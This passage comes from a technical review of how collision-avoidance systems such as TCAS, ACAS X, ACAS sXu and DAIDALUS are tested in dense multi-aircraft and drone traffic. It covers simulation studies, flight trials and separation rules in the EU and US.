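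Tang and colleagues illustrate the problem with three TCAS-equipped aircraft. Aircraft 1 is cruising at 14,500 feet, aircraft 2 is descending from 16,000 feet, and aircraft 3 is climbing slowly from 14,800 feet. To resolve the conflict between the first two, TCAS instructs aircraft 1 to descend and aircraft 2 to climb. This creates a conflict between aircraft 2 and aircraft 3, which were no threat to each other before. Aircraft 3 cannot escape downwards because of aircraft 1, and Tang and colleagues conclude that a collision could follow.

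The model assumes that pilots always respond after five seconds and comply perfectly. More importantly, it resolves conflicts one pair at a time and leaves out the rules that TCAS uses for simultaneous threats, so some of the collisions it generates might not happen with the complete system. The search is exhaustive only for this simplified version of TCAS. It does not estimate how often these traffic situations occur, though Tang and colleagues describe them as notably rare at current traffic densities.

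Some evidence suggests that the problem is not just a product of the simplified model. Tang, Piera and Ruiz (2014) describe a related Petri net in *A causal model to explore the ACAS induced collisions*. They also used InCAS, a EUROCONTROL simulator for replaying TCAS incidents, to illustrate a scenario with several threats. In it, TCAS version 7.1 issues two advisories without accounting for their effects on other traffic, and fails to prevent a collision. This shows that such a failure is possible in a simulator based on the TCAS logic, but not how likely it is. A follow-up, *A discrete-event modeling approach for the analysis of TCAS-induced collisions*, adds variation in how quickly pilots respond.

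### Proofs for any number of aircraft

A proof can cover any number of aircraft if each has an escape manoeuvre that does not depend on what the others do. Suppose every aircraft reserves a circular patch of airspace in which it can keep turning indefinitely. If no two patches overlap, all the aircraft are safe once they all start circling. Checking the aircraft in pairs is enough, because each one can use the same manoeuvre to avoid all the others.

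The drawback is that this requires a lot of space. An aircraft flying at 250 knots and turning at 3 degrees per second traces a circle with a radius of about 8,060 feet. With a margin that keeps neighbours 500 feet apart, each patch covers about 5.9 square nautical miles. Tang and colleagues report that TCAS was designed for up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or one per 3.3 square nautical miles. At that density, the patches could not all fit at the same altitude.

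Slow drones need much less room, and drones that can hover need even less. At 30 knots and the same turn rate, the turning radius is about 970 feet, and a patch with a 25-foot margin covers less than a tenth of a square nautical mile.

Cleaveland and colleagues list Tomlin and colleagues, Platzer and Clarke, and Loos and colleagues among the teams that designed and verified their own horizontal avoidance manoeuvres. Designing a manoeuvre with a proof in mind is easier than verifying an existing system that relies on a huge table. But such a proof applies only to aircraft that fly that manoeuvre, so it provides no guarantee for ACAS X.

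## Simulating and flying dense drone traffic

Encounter tests end soon after the aircraft pass each other. Simulations of UAS traffic management (UTM) follow hundreds or thousands of drones to their destinations, so a drone that turns to avoid one neighbour may meet another a minute later. Flight trials use real aircraft and sensors, but far fewer aircraft. NASA's Flight Test 3 had at most three real aircraft in an encounter, and its later helicopter trial had two.

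### Conflicts that cause other conflicts

In these traffic simulations, a conflict is a prediction that two drones will come too close within a set look-ahead time. If they actually do, that is a loss of separation, also called an intrusion. Most of the simulations predict conflicts by extending both paths in straight lines. If d is the intruder's position relative to the drone and v its relative velocity, the time to closest approach and the miss distance are

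t = −(d · v) / |v|² and miss distance = √(|d|² − t²|v|²).

For example, an intruder 1,000 metres ahead and 40 metres to one side, closing at 20 metres per second, will pass 40 metres away in 50 seconds. With a look-ahead of five minutes, this is a conflict if the required distance is 50 metres, but not if it is 32 metres.

To measure knock-on conflicts, researchers simulate the same traffic with avoidance switched off and then with it switched on. The domino effect parameter (DEP) compares the number of conflicts in the two runs:

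DEP = conflicts with avoidance on / conflicts with avoidance off − 1.

Suppose 20 drones cross an area and have 10 conflicts with avoidance off. With avoidance on, 7 of these still arise, 3 disappear because an earlier manoeuvre changed a drone's path, and 6 new ones appear. The total rises from 10 to 13, so the DEP is 0.3. A positive DEP does not by itself mean that avoidance makes the traffic less safe, because the drones may resolve the new conflicts too.

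A simple model shows how density could raise the DEP. If each conflict causes k further conflicts on average, and each of those causes another k, the total is the original number times 1 + k + k² + …, or 1/(1 − k). The DEP is then k/(1 − k). A detour through denser traffic passes more drones, so k should grow with density. If doubling the density raises k from 0.2 to 0.4, the DEP rises from 0.25 to 0.67. If doubling it again raises k to 0.8, the DEP rises to 4, and at k = 1 the chain reaction never ends. In *The Relationship Between Traffic Stability and Capacity for Decentralized Airspace*, Sunil, Maas and colleagues use the DEP to derive a still incomplete model of how such chain reactions limit the capacity of an airspace.

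Another common measure can hide chain reactions. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) calculates an intrusion prevention rate, the share of conflicts that do not end in a loss of separation. This rate suits the study's encounters, which each have one ownship and one intruder. But in dense traffic, a method with 100 conflicts and 5 losses of separation would score 95 percent, while one with 300 conflicts and 9 losses would score 97 percent, even though its drones come too close nearly twice as often.

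### Over a thousand drones at one altitude

Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2019), in *Analysis of Conflict Resolution Methods for Manned and Unmanned Aviation*, compared four avoidance methods in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator. Between 1,080 and 1,440 quadcopters were in the air at once over 900 square nautical miles, all at the same altitude. Each had a straight route of 15 to 20 nautical miles. A loss of separation meant coming within 50 metres horizontally and 65 feet vertically, and the look-ahead time was five minutes. The methods were:

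- **Modified Voltage Potential (MVP)**, which calculates a push away from each intruder and adds the pushes together.
- **Space Solution Diagram (SSD)**, which maps the speeds and headings that would lead to a loss of separation with any intruder, then chooses one outside that area.
- **A coordinated method**, in which drones exchange proposed manoeuvres until these no longer conflict or a limit ends the exchange.
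- **A central cost method**, which scores a set of alternative paths by length, change of speed and distance from other drones, then picks the cheapest.

Avoidance manoeuvres created secondary conflicts, and their number rose with density. MVP had the fewest losses of separation at every density. This is surprising because MVP works out its manoeuvres one pair at a time, while SSD considers all intruders together. Adding the pushes is also a weakness, since equal pushes from the left and right cancel out. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that MVP does well because its detours are short. Longer detours use more airspace and can therefore set off longer chains of conflicts.

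The ranking may not hold in other traffic. The researchers ran each scenario only three times, and they point out that the designers of a similar coordinated method reported safe separation for 48 drones in 22 square nautical miles. That is 2.2 drones per square nautical mile, compared with at most 1.6 in the researchers' simulations.

Even at 1.6 drones per square nautical mile, three drones would seldom converge at the same moment. If the drones are spread evenly and fly at 30 knots in random directions with avoidance off, each would have about two conflicts per flight. The chance that another conflict reaches its closest point within ten seconds of a given one is about 2 percent, rising to about 40 percent within five minutes. The simulation therefore tests overlapping or successive conflicts well, but it contains few encounters in which ACAS X would have to respond to several urgent threats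 at once.

Ribeiro and colleagues cite a forecast that Paris will have more than a million drones per 10,000 square nautical miles in 2035, over 60 times the highest density they simulated. They lacked the computing power to simulate that many.

### Planning and avoidance over Vienna

The European project Metropolis II simulated drone deliveries in a cylinder of airspace over Vienna, 8 kilometres wide and 500 feet high. In the city centre, the drones had to follow the streets. Veytia, Badea and colleagues, in *Metropolis II*, compare three ways to keep them apart:

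- The centralised concept plans every flight to be free of conflicts before take-off and has no avoidance in flight.
- The decentralised concept has no such planning, and drones avoid each other by changing speed or altitude.
- The hybrid concept does both.

Drones had to stay 32 metres apart horizontally or 25 feet vertically, and the look-ahead time was ten seconds. The researchers simulated five traffic levels, from 1,660 to 8,290 aircraft, with nine random sets of traffic for each scenario. They label the aircraft counts both as aircraft per scenario and as aircraft in flight at the same time. The first label is more plausible, because departures were spread over an hour and a drone flying at 20 knots could cross the area in 13 minutes. If so, perhaps 1,800 drones were in the air at once at the highest traffic level. NLR's *Metropolis 2*, a summary of the project, instead mentions densities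 of up to 5,000 drones.

At the two highest traffic levels, the decentralised concept had about ten times as many conflicts per flight as the other two. But it had about as many intrusions as the centralised concept, and slightly more only at the highest level. The drones resolved most of the extra conflicts in flight. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, central planning was no safer than purely reactive avoidance even in simulations without random disturbances.

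The hybrid concept had the fewest intrusions at every traffic level. Some of this advantage came from its routes, which sent many drones around the city centre on ring roads and roughly halved the peak density there. When Veytia and colleagues compared the concepts with equal numbers of aircraft in the centre, its advantage shrank. The hybrid also had by far the longest delays, which rose steeply with traffic.

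The researchers also added up to 100 rogue aircraft, which followed the streets but changed altitude at random and ignored all other traffic. Intrusions rose with the number of rogue aircraft under all three concepts, but rose least under the hybrid one. Wind of up to 3 knots caused few extra intrusions under the centralised concept, but 5 knots caused more, presumably because drones no longer kept to their planned times.

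Neither the Vienna study nor the quadcopter study identifies a density at which avoidance fails. Both show how often drones came too close in dense traffic, but they count conflicts pair by pair and don't record whether a third drone blocked an escape. They therefore cannot show how many of these cases a test with two drones would also have found.

### Keeping drones out

A traffic system can also stay safe by refusing entry to drones. *Short-Term Guidance Algorithm on a Drone Road System* (2025) simulates drones on a network of multi-lane aerial roads. New drones appear at random times, and the simulation drops any that fail a check at the entrance. The paper therefore distinguishes the generation rate, the number of drones that appear per lane per second, from the injection rate, the number that get in. *PB-STDG* (2026), which tests a prediction-based guidance method in a similar system,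 notes that the injection rate can be much lower than the generation rate in dense traffic.

If 100 drones request entry and the system admits 50, a low collision rate may mean that the system avoids collisions well, or only that it halved the traffic. Testers need to compare guidance methods at the same injection rate, or penalize each refusal in the score. *PB-STDG* also leaves out errors in satellite positioning, which makes close spacing look easier than it would be in flight.

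### Correcting fused solutions

*Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts from utility fusion, as ACAS X does, but then adds a correction learned from encounters with several aircraft. In terms of costs, the method is

C(s, a) = f(C(s₁, a), …, C(sₙ, a)) + δ(s, a),

where f is the combining rule and δ is the correction for action a in the complete situation s.

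The correction could solve a problem with plain fusion, which never alerts if the system would stay silent about each intruder on its own. For example, suppose an ownship has one intruder above it and another below, and for each intruder the penalty is 0.004 for staying silent and 0.005 for climbing. Plain fusion takes the larger penalty for each action, which gives 0.004 for silence and 0.005 for a climb, so the system does not alert. If training has shown that waiting is dangerous between two intruders, the correction might add 0.003 to the penalty for silence, raising it to 0.007, and the system would climb.

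Such a correction can only be as good as the multi-aircraft encounters used to train it. If the training traffic contains few sandwich encounters, the network is unlikely to learn to alert early in them. Engineers would also find a neural network's correction harder to inspect than a table of costs.

### Flying on to the destination

Most tests of detect and avoid are open-loop: they end once the aircraft are clear of each other. A closed-loop test continues as each aircraft returns to its route, which may start a new conflict. *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (Romani de Oliveira, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2023) tested two systems this way: DAIDALUS, a NASA algorithm that meets the detect-and-avoid standard for larger drones, and a prototype of ACAS sXu. Few published studies have run the actual ACAS software for small drones with several aircraft.

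Four simulated aircraft flew in an area about 20 kilometres across, with origins and destinations around its edge. The simulations covered all 122,416 combinations that the rules allowed, rather than encounters drawn at random. In most tests the aircraft stayed at 500 feet and could only turn. A run counted as a timeout if any aircraft had not arrived after 1,000 seconds.

In some runs, Romani de Oliveira and colleagues also gave the aircraft a fixed order of priority and suppressed alerts about lower-priority aircraft. The table gives extra fuel as an average and the other results as shares of all combinations.

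| System and target distance | Added priorities | Extra fuel | Any pair within 2,000 feet | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIDALUS, 4,000 feet | No | 9.71% | 0.0065% | 1.6% |
| DAIDALUS, 4,000 feet | Yes | 4.83% | 0.0041% | 0 |
| DAIDALUS, 4,000 feet, climbs allowed | Yes | 4.38% | 0 | 0 |
| DAIDALUS, 2,000 feet | Yes | 1.3% | 11% | 0 |
| ACAS sXu, 2,000 feet | No | 20.7% | 4.1% | 0.16% |
| ACAS sXu, 2,000 feet | Yes | 10.9% | 20% | 0.0018% |

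The timeouts are the most important result here, because a test that ends at "clear of conflict" would miss them. Each aircraft decides separately how to return to its route, and the group can fall into a livelock, repeating the same manoeuvres endlessly. With DAIDALUS and no added priorities, about 2,000 combinations timed out. At that rate, random sampling would find a timeout after about 60 simulations on average, so finding this problem required running simulations past "clear of conflict" but did not require a guided search.

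Livelocks can occur with only two aircraft, as in Stroeve's simulation of drones with ACAS Xu. *Decentralized Air Traffic Management for Advanced Air Mobility* (2021) found livelocks only when aircraft resolved conflicts without an explicit agreement, and their probability was almost the same with three aircraft as with four. Romani de Oliveira and colleagues did not test two aircraft, so their results do not show how many timeouts depended on a third or fourth. They also used their own software, which is not part of either standard, to steer each aircraft back to its route. Better software might prevent some of the timeouts.

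Adding priorities nearly eliminated timeouts for both systems. It slightly reduced the share of DAIDALUS runs in which a pair came within 2,000 feet, but raised the share for sXu from 4.1 to 20 percent. The researchers suspect that the added order contradicts the priority rules already built into sXu. Allowing DAIDALUS to climb helped much more. The share of runs in which a pair came within DAIDALUS's target of 4,000 feet fell from 2.4 percent to 0.00089 percent, or about one combination in the whole set.

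These figures are a poor basis for choosing between the two systems. With a target of 4,000 feet, DAIDALUS naturally keeps aircraft more than 2,000 feet apart more often. The fairest comparison is between the two runs with a 2,000-foot target and added priorities, where DAIDALUS did better on both separation and fuel. But those priorities seem to interfere with sXu, which also could not use its vertical advisories. Aircraft 2,000 feet apart are also far from colliding, since the limit for a near mid-air collision between small drones is 50 feet horizontally.

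An earlier NASA comparison of DAIDALUS with ACAS Xu found that the two broadly agreed and that Xu coped better with noisy sensors. That comparison used a single intruder and ended before the aircraft returned to their routes. Romani de Oliveira and colleagues tested sXu instead of Xu, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the NASA finding. They do show that open-loop results may reveal little about safety over a complete flight. The number and size of the first avoidance turns predicted extra fuel use well, but explained only about 11 percent of the variation in how often aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. The exact percentage is uncertain because this analysis covered only a few set-ups.

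### Two or three real aircraft

NASA flew more than 200 encounters in the first part of Flight Test 3 in 2015. In *Operational Overview for UAS Integration in the NAS Project*, Valkov, Sternberg and Marston describe how Ikhana, a Predator B drone, met one or two crewed aircraft over the California desert, so at most three real aircraft converged in any encounter. The drone carried radar, and the tests compared several algorithms for keeping it clear of traffic.

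Flying even three aircraft close together safely took a lot of preparation. Some encounters had only 200 feet of planned vertical separation, so the crews first flew in formation to compare altimeters. One intruder's altimeter read 60 feet higher than the drone's, and another's read 100 feet higher. Crews restarted a run if an aircraft was more than 5 to 10 seconds off its planned time, depending on the encounter. At 140 knots, an aircraft covers about 1,200 feet in 5 seconds. Two intruders could both meet the 5-second limit and still arrive 10 seconds apart.

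Other safety rules excluded some of the behaviour that multi-aircraft tests are meant to reveal. When the drone was following TCAS automatically, crews had to abort the test if the drone began to manoeuvre in the unexpected direction. Intruder pilots were not to follow a TCAS advisory that contradicted the agreed abort procedure, unless they believed other traffic had caused it. These rules are sensible when people are on board, but they would stop a test just as an unexpected interaction began.

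In the second part of Flight Test 3, a crewed aircraft stood in for a drone among real and virtual traffic. NASA ended this part after three data flights because the system did not perform well enough. According to Valkov and colleagues, the planned vertical separation of 400 feet was also sometimes too large to trigger the alerts the researchers wanted to study.

NASA later used virtual aircraft on a larger scale. *Flight Evaluation of In-Flight Strategic Path Planning Automation for Future High-Density Operations* (Barrows, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with two helicopters and up to 330 virtual aircraft in a simulated city airspace. One helicopter carried software that plans conflict-free paths well ahead, and the other acted as the intruder. All the aircraft, real and virtual, shared their intended routes.

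The software met or exceeded every performance target in airspace with some restricted areas. It was less successful in flow corridors, where aircraft had less room to manoeuvre. Barrows and colleagues also found sensitivity to errors in the wind forecast, which simulations without wind would not reveal.

However, only two real aircraft converged, and the software worked at the planning stage instead of at the last moment. The virtual traffic appears to have been a recording. If so, it could not react to the helicopters, and their manoeuvres could not set off a chain of avoidance manoeuvres among the virtual aircraft.

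Flight trials are too small to measure rare failures. Even 200 encounters without a failure would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 1.5 percent. The rate in Asmar and Kochenderfer's simulations of three aircraft with ACAS X was less than a tenth of that. Flight trials are useful instead for checking the assumptions used in simulations, such as those about altimeter errors, wind and timing.

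### Using the real software in dense simulations

Dense simulations mostly use simple avoidance rules, partly because certified logic takes long to run. Romani de Oliveira and colleagues needed about 78 seconds on one processor core to run each four-aircraft simulation with sXu, compared with 0.065 seconds with DAIDALUS. Running every combination therefore took about 110 days of processor time for each sXu set-up. Neural networks that imitate the ACAS tables would be faster, but the researchers found none that could handle more than one intruder.

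The computing time is still manageable for a few dense scenarios. Simulating four aircraft took 78 seconds, or about 20 seconds per flight. At that rate, the 8,290 flights of the busiest Vienna scenario would take about 45 hours on one core. The simulation would actually take longer, since each drone would have more neighbours to track, but researchers could divide the work among many cores. It would show how often sXu has to deal with several threats at once in plausible traffic, which neither the Vienna study nor the four-aircraft tests can show.

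### Rules on separation between drones

Researchers have had to choose their own separation distances. Ribeiro and colleagues found no standard distance between drones as of 2019, so they used 50 metres because it was common in research. The Vienna study used 32 metres, so two drones passing 40 metres apart at the same altitude would count as a failure only in Ribeiro's study.

The European Union's U-space regulation, which has applied since January 2023, relies mainly on planning to keep drones apart. Within designated U-space airspace, a service provider may authorise a drone flight only if its planned path does not overlap in space and time with another authorised flight. Providers must also inform operators about nearby traffic. The regulation sets no minimum distance in metres between drones and does not prescribe collision avoidance tests with several aircraft.

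In the United States, the FAA proposed a rule in August 2025, known as Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. It would have operators share their planned flights and resolve conflicts between those flights in advance, and it would leave much of the technical detail to industry standards. Any final rule could differ.

Industry standards for detect and avoid set numerical limits, but these mainly protect aircraft other than small drones. Romani de Oliveira and colleagues describe a 2,000-foot distance that small drones must keep from crewed aircraft and large drones. Under the ASTM standard F3442, the rate at which a drone breaches this distance with the system on, divided by the rate with it off, must be no more than 0.4. In the four-aircraft tests without added priorities, sXu's ratio was 0.052, well below the limit, but the ratio does not count timeouts, which ended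 about 200 of the combinations.
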